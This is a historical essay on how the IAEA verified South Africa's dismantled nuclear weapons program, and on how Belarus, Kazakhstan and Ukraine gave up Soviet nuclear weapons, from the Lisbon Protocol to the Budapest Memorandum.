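A gap of that size was well within the measurement error, so it was not evidence that South Africa had hidden anything, but it was not reassuring either. South Africa maintained that the missing U-235 was in the waste. Cochran pointed out that more accurate measurements could as easily widen the gap as close it.

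### Fifteen years of records

South Africa submitted its initial report on 30 October 1991, and inspections began in November. It first offered the operating records of the Y Plant, but the team considered them insufficient. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the corporation then added accounting records, electricity consumption, the history of uranium imports, and the records of a second, larger plant that made reactor fuel. Safeguards agreements require a state to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s, which was lucky for the inspectors.

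The team calculated a U-235 balance for each plant and found an "apparent discrepancy" in both. It did not use the corporation's yearly figures for material unaccounted for, which the corporation had produced for financial audits. Plant managers had been unwilling to stop production long enough to drain the equipment and measure what was inside. In September 1992 the team nevertheless reported that it had found no evidence that South Africa's inventory of nuclear material or its list of facilities was incomplete.

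The team had also looked for undeclared sites, and it visited one used by the weapons program without recognizing it. Acting on information it had received, it asked to see Vastrap, a Defence Force site in the Kalahari. The inspectors found a corrugated-metal building with a large concrete ramp, which their hosts said the Air Force used for storage and as a workshop. They took environmental samples and correctly reported no evidence of nuclear testing, as South Africa had never carried out a test there. But Stumpf later mentioned that in 1987 South Africa had put up a corrugated-iron shed over one of the site's two nuclear test shafts. The inspectors had probably been inside that shed, beside a shaft almost 200 metres deep.

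Stumpf held, as de Klerk did, that South Africa had no duty to reveal a program it had ended before joining the treaty. Perricos says the inspectors could tell the story was incomplete, because the country had far more HEU than its one research reactor could need. He was relieved when de Klerk disclosed the program, since otherwise the agency would have had to raise the matter itself.

The discrepancy at the Y Plant remained. Richard Hooper, who handled the enrichment question, told PNNL that the U-235 balance could never resolve it because almost all the material was in the waste. He set out to estimate how much HEU the plant could have made while it ran. Records showed which groups of machines were working and when, what went in and what came out. The plant had stopped completely after a runaway gas reaction in August 1979, and HEU production did not resume until July 1981. The plant also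 lost uranium to chemical reactions peculiar to its mixture of gases, which former operators and scientists explained to Hooper. His group went through all fifteen years with hand calculators.

Hooper says he did not know the declared total until he had given his own estimate, so he could not have steered his result towards it. The agency also tested whether the records were genuine. South Africa would not let the originals leave the country but allowed the team to take samples, and the FBI and laboratories in other countries dated the ink and paper. They all reached the same result. Hooper had never doubted that the records were genuine, because after enough pages he recognised the habits of individual record-keepers, which he thought nobody could fake.

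These checks make a forged history very unlikely, though all the evidence came from the corporation itself. The electricity figures are a useful check because enrichment uses a great deal of power, but they began only in 1980, after the plant had made the HEU for the first bomb. The corporation also withheld the shipping papers for some imported uranium to protect its suppliers, so the inspectors could not use them to confirm how much had entered the country.

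By September 1993 the IAEA had carried out 22 inspection missions. *The Denuclearization of Africa* (IAEA, 1993) reported that the inspection team had substantially reduced the apparent discrepancy at the Y Plant and that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the plant could have made about as much HEU as South Africa declared. The team had not yet resolved the discrepancy at the second plant, to which it had given lower priority because that plant was designed to make only low-enriched fuel.

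### Checking bombs that no longer existed

De Klerk's invitation in March 1993 expanded the inspectors' work beyond their usual counting of nuclear material. They also had to judge whether South Africa had destroyed the other parts of the weapons, closed or converted the workshops, and described the program's history truthfully. They had to plan how to detect a restart of the program. Perricos recalled that his team had never seen a nuclear weapon and had to work out what the inspection should involve.

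On 17 March, a week before his speech, de Klerk had ordered officials to destroy the program's documents. They finished on 23 March, leaving inspectors without much of the evidence. Destroying bomb designs keeps them from spreading, but it also removes the means of checking what a state built.

The team used surviving transfer records to compare the HEU that the corporation had sent to Armscor with what Armscor had sent back. It concluded that all the HEU had been returned and was under safeguards. Armscor had also kept some weapon parts and the log books that recorded how it had built each device. The inspectors found that the identification numbers on the parts matched the log books and the dismantling lists.

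South Africa wanted as few people as possible to see the designs, so it allowed Perricos only one colleague from a nuclear-weapon state. The papers were in Afrikaans, so he brought a Norwegian who had lived in Belgium and could read Dutch, a closely related language. They spent about four days in a vault cross-checking documents.

The records were incomplete. Nobody had recorded how Armscor dismantled the experimental models or the oldest device, which it had kept for a demonstration test. Nobody had tracked the natural and depleted uranium used in the program either, because the staff regarded it as ordinary metal. Neither kind can fuel a bomb of the South African type, so these gaps mattered much less than a gap in the HEU accounts would have.

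When the checks were done, the team recommended destroying the remaining sensitive parts and drawings and, after waiting three months in case questions arose, the archive as well. It counted an item as destroyed if rebuilding it from its remains would take longer or cost more than designing it again. Perricos describes trucks carrying the papers into the desert, where the inspectors and their hosts burned them, so a later team could not repeat his check. His own notes went to Blix's safe, and he does not know what became of them.

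The agency applied a similar standard to the Kalahari shafts, which had to be made harder to restore than new ones would be to dig. Hooper watched the first attempt to fill them, which failed because Armscor's crew poured in sand so quickly that it trapped air, and the air blew the sand back out. The crew filled the shafts with sand and reinforced concrete between 26 and 30 July 1993, while inspectors watched.

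### The wording of the finding

The agency wrote that what the team had seen was "consistent with the declared scope" of the program, and that it had found "no indication" that any sensitive component remained in usable form. In a later statement, the IAEA called the language of these findings "carefully drafted wording". The agency did not certify that South Africa had disarmed completely. Stumpf described the outcome as a positive verdict by the General Conference. That slightly overstates it, because the IAEA resolution "takes note" of the report and asks South Africa to remain transparent.

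A finding of "no indication" is only as reliable as the search behind it, and the 1992 report had used similar words while an entire bomb program was still secret. The 1993 search was far better because the inspectors knew what they were looking for, could talk to the people who had done the work, and could visit places they chose themselves. Perricos considered access the most important factor, and he recalls a letter from South Africa promising it "anytime, anyplace", though Stumpf's version of the promise ended with "within reason".

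Much of this went beyond what inspectors had the right to demand under a safeguards agreement in 1993. It depended on a government that wanted to be believed, because it had disarmed partly to end its isolation. Stumpf thought foreign pressure during the investigation was unnecessary and might have derailed it in other circumstances. But the pressure also helped, because the suspicion de Klerk complained about was one reason he disclosed the program, and the disclosure gave the inspectors most of what they needed to check it.

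After 1993, inspectors kept visiting former Armscor equipment to confirm that its new owners were using it for peaceful purposes, and spent years measuring traces of HEU in thousands of waste drums at Pelindaba. Albright reports that these measurements slightly raised the declared stock. Strictly speaking, the original declaration had been incomplete, though he gives no sign that anyone had hidden the material. South Africa adopted the Additional Protocol in 2002, which gave inspectors a legal right to much of the wider access the country had been granting voluntarily. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* reports that the IAEA's statement for 2010 was the first to include South Africa among the states where the agency had found no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities.

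## Having weapons without controlling them: Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, governments argued about who owned its nuclear weapons. There were about 29,000, more than two-thirds of them in Russia and most of the rest in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, traces what these three new countries did with the weapons on their territory, using archives in the former Soviet Union and the United States and interviews with participants. Most of the figures in the table are hers.

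| State | Long-range missiles | Bombers | Tactical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 176, with 1,240 warheads | 44, with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles | About 2,600; gone by June 1992 |
| Kazakhstan | 104, with 1,040 warheads | 40, with 370 nuclear cruise missiles | Number uncertain; gone by January 1992 |
| Belarus | 81, with one warhead each | None | More than 100; gone by spring 1992 |

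The counts of tactical weapons are rough. For Belarus, the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance* gives 725. The Soviet army was already moving tactical weapons to Russia in late 1991, so part of the gap between counts may come from their dates. On paper, the long-range forces alone gave Ukraine the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal and Kazakhstan the fourth-largest. In February 1992 the American ambassador to Kazakhstan, William Courtney, reported that the country had a larger arsenal than China or Britain but did not control it. The National Security Archive (2014), a research institute in Washington, has published his cable.

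### Location, ownership and control

Whether the three countries "had" nuclear weapons depends on what "had" means. A weapon can be on a country's territory but under a foreign army's control, as American weapons are in some allied countries. A country can claim legal ownership, which matters when someone has to pay for the uranium inside. It can have administrative control, meaning that the troops who guard and service the weapon answer to its government. Or it can have operational control, meaning that it can fire the weapon.

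In December 1991 all three countries had nuclear weapons on their soil, but none could fire the long-range ones. The Soviet military had built its strategic forces as a single system, with command cables running from the missile bases to Moscow, and the new governments could not easily divide it along their borders. On 21 December the members of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a loose association of former Soviet republics, agreed to keep nuclear weapons under single control. Only Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, and Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the joint CIS forces, had authority to order a launch. Russia also kept the arming and launch codes.

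Some commentators think this settles the question. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* disagrees, arguing that the codes could be broken and that the tactical weapons did not need them. Bourdais Park and Chung (2022), in *Sovereignty and trading states*, also group the three countries with South Africa as the only ones to have given up existing nuclear weapons.

The point about tactical weapons is sound but applies to only a few months, since the last of them left Belarus in spring 1992 and Ukraine by June. During those months Ukraine showed that it could hold on to them. President Leonid Kravchuk stopped the shipments to Russia in late February, saying he had no guarantee that Russia was destroying the warheads, and let them resume only in April, after Yeltsin had agreed to a way of checking this.

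The point about the codes is harder to assess. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* gives the time needed to break them only as "in due course", and breaking them would have solved only part of the problem. Kazakhstan's missiles were aimed at the United States, and Budjeryn thinks a country without a missile industry would have found it nearly impossible to seize and re-aim them. Ukraine had a missile industry but depended on Russia to maintain the warheads.

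The two sides are partly answering different questions. On any given day in 1992, only Moscow could have launched the missiles. Over several years, a determined government in Kyiv might have changed that. If so, Ukraine was giving up something closer to the ability to develop nuclear weapons than to a working arsenal. A government could also have influence without launch control, because it could keep inspectors and removal crews away from missile silos on its territory. This affected the first agreement the three countries signed with Washington.

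### The Lisbon Protocol

In July 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), under which each would cut its deployed strategic warheads from about 10,000 to below 6,000. Neither had ratified it when the Soviet Union dissolved. American officials first wanted only Russia to ratify the treaty in the Soviet Union's place, while Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine made side agreements with Moscow. All three refused because they wanted the same standing as Russia. They had leverage because American inspectors could not check missiles in Ukraine or Kazakhstan without those governments' permission.

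Russia's foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, objected that a country that meant to be nuclear-free could not join a treaty about nuclear arsenals. His argument was incomplete, since START limited missiles, bombers and launchers and only estimated the warheads on them. But the difficulty was real, because if the three countries joined START as heirs of the Soviet Union, they might also claim to inherit its status as a nuclear-weapon state, and the NPT did not allow new ones.

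The United States was anxious to prevent this and drafted a protocol, which the five governments signed in Lisbon on 23 May 1992. Under Article I of the Lisbon Protocol, the four former Soviet states together took on the Soviet Union's START obligations. Under Article V, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to join the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states "in the shortest possible time". START alone required only reductions, so the Americans also insisted on a letter from each of the three leaders promising to eliminate all nuclear weapons on his territory within seven years.

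The letters, printed with the U.S. State Department's *Lisbon Protocol*, differ in their reservations. President Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan gave an unconditional guarantee in one sentence. Stanislau Shushkevich, who headed the Belarusian parliament, made his guarantee conditional on Russia being ready to take the weapons. Kravchuk asserted Ukraine's "right to control over the non-use" of the weapons on its territory, in effect a right to veto a launch, and said that Ukraine would take its security interests into account.

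The protocol left ownership unsettled. Kozyrev attached a statement saying that Russia already considered the three non-nuclear states. Ukraine replied in a note that, as a legal successor to the Soviet Union, it had a legitimate right to nuclear weapons and was renouncing them voluntarily. In November 1992 the Russian parliament approved START on condition that Russia would not exchange the ratification documents until all three had joined the NPT. The condition was meant to put pressure on the three, but it also allowed the slowest of them to hold up a treaty that both Washington and Moscow wanted. START did not take effect until Ukraine joined the NPT on 5 December 1994.

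### Nunn–Lugar

Much of the American concern in late 1991 was about theft. The Soviet economy was collapsing, and the people who guarded, stored and designed nuclear weapons were falling into poverty. Senator Sam Nunn warned Congress that weapons might reach countries run by "the Saddam Husseins of the future". In November he and Senator Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to set aside $400 million a year from the defence budget to help the former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons and convert military industry to civilian work. President George H. W. Bush signed the law on 12 December. The scheme, officially Cooperative Threat Reduction, is usually called Nunn–Lugar.

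The danger extended beyond the new states to Russia. A July 1994 cable from the American embassy in Moscow, also published by the National Security Archive, reported that workers at Russia's two main weapons laboratories had gone three months without pay.

The Nunn–Lugar program paid for the work of disarming, such as destroying silos, rather than for the warheads themselves. This was significant for governments that could not afford the work. When Nunn and Lugar visited Kazakhstan in November 1992, Nazarbayev asked how much of the money his country could count on, and Lugar said that $100–200 million would be available for destroying silos and missiles. Nazarbayev also wanted the Americans to train Kazakh as well as Russian specialists in dismantling.

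### Belarus: disarming without conditions

Belarus needed little persuading to give up the weapons. The 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Ukraine about ten kilometres from the border, had contaminated about a fifth of Belarus. Shushkevich, a nuclear physicist, had entered politics through Chernobyl activism. In July 1990, when Belarus was still a Soviet republic, its parliament declared that it aimed to make the territory nuclear-free and neutral. That summer Belarus and Ukraine, which had held their own seats in the United Nations since 1945, tried to join the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states. Moscow turned them down because they would have had to accept IAEA safeguards.

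His defence minister, Pavel Kazlousky, did want to wait and get a political deal from the West in return, but he hoped to keep a common defence with Russia, not to gain a Belarusian deterrent. The tactical weapons left in spring 1992 without a special deal. That July, Belarus and Russia signed some twenty agreements, which placed the three missile divisions in Belarus under Russian jurisdiction and set a timetable for their removal.

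On 4 February 1993 the Belarusian parliament voted to ratify START and join the NPT, the first of the three to do so, without asking for compensation or security guarantees. The foreign minister, Petr Kravchanka, told deputies that Belarus could not be a nuclear state "either theoretically or practically". Shushkevich called the matter "a farce" because "we have nothing to do with these weapons". None of the opponents Budjeryn describes wanted a Belarusian bomb. Some older Communists wanted Russian missiles to stay as a remnant of Soviet unity and as protection, while the nationalists mainly objected to the military agreements with Russia that parliament was considering at the same time.

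Shushkevich delivered the accession papers in Washington in July 1993 and received an initial $59 million in Nunn–Lugar money. The money came after the vote, so it does little to explain why Belarus acceded, though the country had sought international help with Chernobyl for years and may have expected goodwill to bring some. James Goodby, who negotiated the Nunn–Lugar agreements for the United States, compared the task to "kicking open an open door".

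In 1994 Belarusians elected Alyaksandr Lukashenka president on a platform of closer ties with Russia. In July 1995 he suspended the withdrawal of the eighteen missiles still in the country. He told missile troops at Lida that sending the weapons away had been a political mistake, since Belarus and Russia would soon unite. According to the Arms Control Association, he also threatened twice to keep some weapons if NATO deployed nuclear weapons in Poland.

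Lukashenka could not have fired these missiles and did not claim them for Belarus, but he used their presence there as leverage. Because Russia controlled the weapons, hosting them did not breach the NPT, so Belarus could have kept them and stayed in the treaty. Russia did station nuclear weapons in Belarus again decades later, but in 1995 it wanted its missiles back. Its defence minister, Pavel Grachev, went to Minsk that December and promised closer military cooperation. After a further delay, the last missile left in November 1996. According to the Arms Control Association, a constitutional crisis in Belarus that month forced Lukashenka to finish the withdrawal. Belarus, the first of the three countries to join the NPT, was the last to be rid of the warheads.

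### Kazakhstan's claim to be a temporary nuclear state

Kazakhstan had as much reason as Belarus to dislike nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb at Semipalatinsk, in the east of the republic, on 29 August 1949, and had carried out about 456 tests there by 1989, 116 of them above ground. A protest movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov pressed for the site's closure, and Nazarbayev closed it, with Moscow's agreement, on 29 August 1991. But Suleimenov's movement worked closely with the government, whereas the Chernobyl protesters in Belarus and Ukraine opposed theirs. Nazarbayev could therefore use the anti-nuclear cause when it suited him without being bound by it.

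Nursultan Nazarbayev, Kazakhstan's president, had not wanted the Soviet Union to end, and Kazakhstan was the last republic to declare independence. He worried that Russia would take over Soviet institutions, including the arsenal. In November 1991 he proposed dual control over the weapons so that Kazakhstan would not become a "nuclear hostage". In December he privately assured the American secretary of state, James Baker, that Kazakhstan would disarm and join the NPT. But at a press conference after one of their meetings, he said that it would remain a nuclear state for as long as Russia did. Belarus and Ukraine promised that month to join the treaty as non-nuclear states, but Kazakhstan did not.

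By the spring of 1992 Nazarbayev's officials had built a legal case on the NPT's 1967 cut-off date. The Soviet Union had exploded its first device on Kazakh soil well before then, and Kazakhstan was one of its successors. They argued that Kazakhstan was therefore rightfully a nuclear-weapon state, though only a temporary one because it intended to disarm. The claim to inherit this status was the weak step, since the treaty refers to the state that exploded the device, not the place. Yet Russia's status also rested on inheritance. In January 1992 its foreign ministry had asked other governments to treat Russia as the party to all Soviet treaties, and nobody contested its place among the five nuclear-weapon states. Kazakhstan lacked that acceptance, and in April Baker told Nazarbayev that the treaty offered no "third way".

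Budjeryn doubts that Nazarbayev ever meant to keep a working deterrent. Kazakhstan had uranium mines and a fuel plant but could not enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel, or build missiles or aircraft. Most of the officers at the bases were Slavs whose loyalty the new state could not count on. It also had no obvious enemy to deter, though Nazarbayev sometimes pointed out that it lay between two nuclear powers, Russia and China. His claim kept his options open, gave him something to trade when he visited Washington in May, and kept American attention on Kazakhstan. American officials asked about the warheads first, and Budjeryn finds that some post-Soviet leaders concluded that weapons so important to the Americans must be valuable to them too.

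Three days before the meeting with Bush, Nazarbayev wrote to ask for a promise of "immediate assistance" if anyone attacked Kazakhstan. He also wrote that his country had just joined a collective security treaty with Russia and could now enter the NPT without weapons of its own. He proposed leaving Russian-controlled missiles in Kazakhstan, which the NPT would have allowed. The Bush administration refused because it wanted the weapons out while it had the chance, and because of reports, which Kazakhstan denied, that the country had sold nuclear components to Iran. The Americans offered only the security assurances they gave every non-nuclear member of the NPT. Nazarbayev also had an oil agreement to sign with Chevron, which planned to invest $50 billion over 40 years in the Tengiz field.

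Nazarbayev signed the letter promising to eliminate the weapons on 19 May 1992. Critics at home called it a surrender, and nationalists protested outside parliament. It is fairer to say that he traded a claim to the weapons that he could not have enforced for American friendship and investment, while Kazakhstan still relied on Moscow for its security. Kazakhstan's parliament ratified START on 2 July 1992, before any other party to the treaty, but delayed the NPT vote because the government wanted to receive any concessions that Ukraine might win. Parliament approved the NPT on 13 December 1993, with one deputy voting against, and the last warheads left for Russia in April 1995.

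### Project Sapphire

Kassenova (2022), in *Project Sapphire*, stresses that Kazakhstan's government could not command the missiles but fully controlled the nuclear material and plants on its territory. This material included a stock of uranium enriched to about 90%, which could have been used to make a bomb. The Soviet Union had made the uranium into submarine fuel and left it at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk.

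In September 1993, as Kazakhstan prepared to open its plants to the IAEA, the Ulba director, Vitaly Mette, met an American diplomat, Andy Weber, in the office of a hunting equipment company and told him about the uranium. Mette later sent him a note that read "U235, 90 percent, 600 kilos". In early 1994 Nazarbayev allowed an American expert to test the metal, which workers kept in a building with an old padlock. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* explains that Washington and Kazakhstan then had to consult Russia because Moscow might claim the uranium and the aircraft carrying it would have to cross Russian airspace. Yeltsin showed no interest, and Russia, which had insisted on receiving every warhead, let the uranium go to the United States.

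Thirty-one Americans worked twelve-hour days at the plant from 14 October to 11 November 1994, packing the uranium into 448 containers. Air Force transport planes then flew it to the United States to be blended down into reactor fuel. The Pentagon and the Energy Department paid for the operation, and the State Department reimbursed the plant. According to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*, neither government has confirmed how much Kazakhstan received, though people believe it was tens of millions of dollars.

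Sources differ on the weight of the uranium. Budjeryn gives 500 kg, the National Security Archive 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) and Kassenova almost 600 kg, while RFE/RL and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* both give 581 kg. The measured weight is probably 581 kg, and 600 kg the round number that Mette first gave Weber. Kassenova says the uranium was enough for 20 bombs, but it would have made ten at the 55 kg that South Africa used in each of its cores.

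Kazakhstan's offer of this uranium to Washington is the best evidence that its renunciation was sincere. Its leaders made the offer on their own initiative, at a time when, according to RFE/RL, Iranian agents were looking for Soviet nuclear material across Central Asia. Kazakhstan had no enrichment plant, but with this stock it did not need one to build a bomb. It would still have needed a design, a team and years of work.

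### How close Ukraine came to control

Ukraine went furthest towards controlling the weapons on its soil. In April 1992 Kravchuk ordered the defence ministry to take "administrative" control of the strategic forces, and the ministry set up a centre to oversee everything except command and launch. Bomber crews at two bases and many missile units had sworn loyalty to Ukraine by mid-1992, and the guards at the four central warhead stores had done so by mid-1993. But the top missile commanders stayed under their Soviet oath until early 1994.

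At a meeting of Ukraine's Defence Council on 2 April 1992, officials asked about a "blocking button" that would let Ukraine prevent a launch. Yakov Aizenberg, whose firm in Kharkiv designed missile guidance systems, replied that one could not be added without Russia's agreement. Kravchuk therefore had no technical means of exercising the right of veto he claimed in his letter to Bush a month later.

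Ukraine had industry that neither Belarus nor Kazakhstan could match. A factory in Dnipropetrovsk had built the 46 SS-24s, the newest missiles on Ukrainian soil, and Russia relied on it to service some of its own missiles. Stanislav Konyukhov, the chief designer there, suggested continuing this work in exchange for Russian maintenance of the warheads in Ukraine. But even he eventually proposed replacing the SS-24s with conventional missiles.

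Volodymyr Tolubko, a retired missile general and member of parliament, was one of the few people to argue openly for a lasting deterrent. In July 1993 he proposed keeping the SS-24s, but conceded that Ukraine lacked the money and time to run a nuclear force without Russia. The foreign ministry answered that Moscow would agree to joint operation only in return for a close political and military union, which most Ukrainian leaders wanted to avoid. Volodymyr Horbulin, later the president's national security adviser, also named time and money as the main obstacles. Both men knew the missiles well, and Tolubko wanted to keep them, so their judgements suggest that an independent Ukrainian deterrent would have required more money and time than the government was willing to commit.

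Ukraine's leaders based their case on ownership instead. In a December 1992 memorandum to Western embassies, the foreign ministry wrote that Ukraine had deliberately not tried to gain control of the nuclear explosives, in keeping with the NPT, but that it owned every component of the warheads on its soil. That included the highly enriched uranium, which had a market price. As the owner, Ukraine could ask for payment for what it gave up, and it also wanted promises about its security.

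## Weapons exchanged for security promises: Ukraine

On 16 July 1990, while Ukraine was still a Soviet republic, its parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, declared that the country intended to become a neutral state that would not receive, manufacture or acquire nuclear weapons. Ivan Drach, a leader of the opposition movement Rukh, had proposed the non-nuclear clause in what he later called the "Chernobyl mood". The drafters also had a strategic reason. Volodymyr Vasylenko, who helped write the declaration, argued that any nuclear force in Ukraine would depend on Russian technology and control systems, so a nuclear Ukraine could never be fully independent of Moscow.

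Once the Soviet Union began to break up, the same wish for independence led Rukh to take a harder line. In September 1991 Yeltsin suggested moving all Soviet nuclear weapons to Russia. Vyacheslav Chornovil, another Rukh leader, replied that Ukraine had as much right to inherit them as Russia did, and that it was "odd" for one state to hand its arsenal to another. He still wanted the weapons eliminated, but gradually and through treaties. Budjeryn finds that nearly all the Ukrainian politicians who later resisted a quick handover also expected to disarm eventually. They disagreed with the government about how fast to disarm and what Ukraine should get first.

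### What Kyiv asked for

In December 1991 President Kravchuk agreed with the other former Soviet republics to send the tactical weapons away by mid-1992 and to eliminate the strategic ones by 1994. Within weeks, Ukraine and Russia were quarrelling over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet based there, and on 13 February 1992 six bombers flew from a Ukrainian base to Russia and never returned. When Kravchuk halted the tactical shipments later that month, American officials guessed, correctly in Budjeryn's view, that he wanted a more equal relationship with Russia and security guarantees from the West rather than to keep the weapons.

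Kravchuk may have had less leverage than the halt suggested. The Russian military ran the shipments almost alone and finished them in early May, weeks ahead of the deadline. Kravchuk was visiting Washington at the time and learned from journalists' questions that the shipments were finished.

On 9 April 1992 the Rada backed Kravchuk with a resolution that, for the first time, made security guarantees a condition of disarming. In September Yuri Kostenko, the environment and nuclear safety minister, presented a longer list of conditions at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. He wanted the other powers to recognise that Ukraine owned the weapons, the United States to make a firm commitment to pay for dismantling them, and the nuclear powers to give Ukraine robust security guarantees. He also wanted Ukraine to get back the uranium and plutonium from the warheads, to use in its power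 stations or sell. Pifer, an American diplomat who worked on the negotiations, writes in *The Trilateral Process* (2011) that Kyiv also cared about how and where the weapons would be destroyed.

Kravchuk used the claim of ownership mainly to seek payment and equal standing with Russia. Kostenko also wanted to keep some of the weapons until Ukraine found another way to protect itself.

The United States quickly offered money, setting aside $175 million for dismantling in the autumn of 1992, but was much less willing to give guarantees. By the end of that year, Borys Tarasyuk, Ukraine's chief negotiator on the subject, could see that he would get only the assurances given to every non-nuclear member of the NPT and general promises that the nuclear powers had already made in the UN Charter and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the founding document of the Conference on Security and Cooperation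 in Europe (CSCE).

Talks with Russia about the uranium stalled in March 1993 because Moscow would not recognise Ukraine as an heir to the arsenal. In April Yeltsin agreed to discuss payment for the uranium in the strategic warheads, but not in the tactical ones, which had already left Ukraine. He described this as goodwill and denied that Ukraine was entitled to payment.

Meanwhile, opinion in the Rada hardened. In a June 1993 debate, Dmytro Pavlychko, who chaired its foreign relations committee, argued for moving "very slowly, very carefully" and for reducing the arsenal under START without joining the NPT. Leonid Kuchma, the prime minister and a former director of the missile factory in Dnipropetrovsk, wanted to keep the factory's 46 SS-24 missiles for the time being and declare Ukraine a temporary nuclear state.

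A deal collapsed that September over the SS-24s. Kravchuk and Yeltsin met at Massandra in Crimea to sign a protocol on removing the warheads within 24 months. At the signing, the Ukrainians realised that the Russian draft covered "all" the warheads in Ukraine. They wanted it to cover only those that START required them to give up, which would have left out the SS-24s. Each SS-24 carried ten warheads, so the wording affected 460 of the 1,240 missile warheads in the country.

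On 18 November 1993 the Rada ratified START and the Lisbon Protocol but rejected the article that obliged Ukraine to join the NPT. It offered to drop its reservations in return for security guarantees and compensation. American diplomats, who had already offered to mediate, now took a leading part. According to Pifer, the Ukrainians expected Washington to be "a friend in court", while the Russians knew that it shared their aim of getting the weapons out of Ukraine. Both sides proved right, as Washington helped Ukraine get compensation but would not give it the security guarantee it wanted.

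### The Trilateral Statement

Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the *Trilateral Statement* in Moscow on January 14, 1994. Ukraine agreed to send every warhead to Russia for dismantling and to join the NPT "in the shortest possible time". In return, Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, the United States would help pay for destroying missiles and silos, and both would give Ukraine security assurances once it had joined the treaty.

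An annex set out the first exchange. Within ten months, Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads and remove the warheads from all its SS-24s, and Russia would deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. The United States would advance Russia $60 million for transport, dismantling and fuel production, and later deduct it from what it owed Russia for uranium from Soviet weapons. Ukrainian observers would watch the dismantling, which addressed the concern Kravchuk had cited when he stopped the shipments of tactical warheads.

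The three governments kept part of the bargain private. The American government's edition, Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement by the Presidents of the United States, Russia, and Ukraine* (1994), omits the annex, and each president also wrote a confidential letter. Budjeryn reports that the payment also covered the uranium in the tactical warheads, something Yeltsin had refused the year before. Neither the statement nor its annex mentions debt, although accounts of the deal often add that Russia forgave part of what Ukraine owed for oil and gas.

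Deseret News' *3-Way Pact Sets Stage for Ukraine Disarmament* reported at the time that Ukraine might eventually earn $1 billion from the uranium. That is about $550,000 for each of the 1,800 warheads mentioned in the article. A Ukrainian and a Russian scientist worked out how much fuel each warhead was worth. They could do this because some people on the Ukrainian side had Soviet security clearances and knew how much material each type of warhead contained.

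The table shows what Ukraine received for each of its main demands, and what it could still withhold if the other side stopped delivering.

| Ukraine's demand | Terms of January 1994 | What Ukraine could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for the uranium | Reactor fuel from Russia, starting with 100 tons of low-enriched uranium | The next trainload of warheads |
| Money for dismantling | At least $175 million from the United States | The destruction of silos and missiles, which lasted until 2001 |
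| Proof that Russia would dismantle the warheads | Ukrainian observers | The next trainload of warheads |
| Protection against attack | Assurances from the United States, Russia and Britain | Nothing, once the last warhead had left |

Ukraine moved faster than the annex required. By 21 July 1994 it had sent 307 warheads to Russia. The Rada had lifted its conditions on START but had not yet agreed to join the NPT.

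Kuchma, who became president that month, at first seemed a risk to the deal. On 2 August he visited the missile division at Pervomaisk and said he intended to keep the SS-24s, with conventional warheads. Budjeryn cannot tell whether he was hedging, protecting the missile industry or seeking better terms. But Ukraine had hyperinflation and needed large loans from the International Monetary Fund, where the United States had great influence. When the American arms control official Thomas Graham came to Kyiv in September to argue for the NPT, he found Ukraine's leaders had already decided to join it.

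They also asked for the security promises to be put in a separate document signed by heads of state. Washington agreed, which helped Kuchma win the vote in the Rada on 16 November. The law still described Ukraine as the owner of the weapons. Under its fourth article, Ukraine would treat the use or threat of force against its territory, or economic coercion, by a nuclear state as "extraordinary circumstances" that jeopardised its supreme interests. The Rada took those words from the NPT's article on withdrawal, so Ukraine was announcing in advance when it might leave the treaty.

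### What the Budapest Memorandum promised

Kuchma, Clinton, Yeltsin and the British prime minister, John Major, signed the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994) in Budapest on 5 December. It has six short paragraphs. In the first five, Russia, Britain and the United States "reaffirm" that they will:

1. "respect the independence and sovereignty and the existing borders of Ukraine";
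2. refrain from "the threat or use of force" against its territorial integrity or political independence, and never use their weapons against it except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter;
3. refrain from economic coercion designed to subordinate Ukraine to their own interests;
4. seek immediate action by the UN Security Council to help Ukraine if it suffers aggression, or a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used";
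5. not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it attacks them or their allies together with a nuclear-weapon state.

In the sixth, all four countries agree to consult if a question arises about these commitments.

Most of the memorandum's promises did, as its text says, reaffirm existing commitments. Russia already had a duty under the UN Charter not to attack Ukraine, and the nuclear powers gave assurances like those in the fourth and fifth paragraphs to other non-nuclear members of the NPT. The memorandum's main additions were to name Ukraine and its borders and to provide for consultations. The December text omitted the American and Russian presidents' January undertaking to recognise that borders could change "only by peaceful and consensual means", though its promises on existing borders and the use of force overlap with much of that undertaking.

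Only the memorandum's fourth paragraph requires the signatories to act on Ukraine's behalf if it is attacked, and only when nuclear weapons are involved. Even then, their only duty is to go to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. For a conventional invasion by Russia, the memorandum therefore provides only for consultation, with Russia as one of the parties.

### Assurance and guarantee

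American negotiators avoided the word "guarantee" because it would have implied a duty to defend Ukraine. The usual example of a guarantee is Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, under which NATO members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Article 5 lets each member decide what action it thinks necessary, but NATO's joint commands, shared plans and troops on allied territory give an attacker good reason to expect a response.

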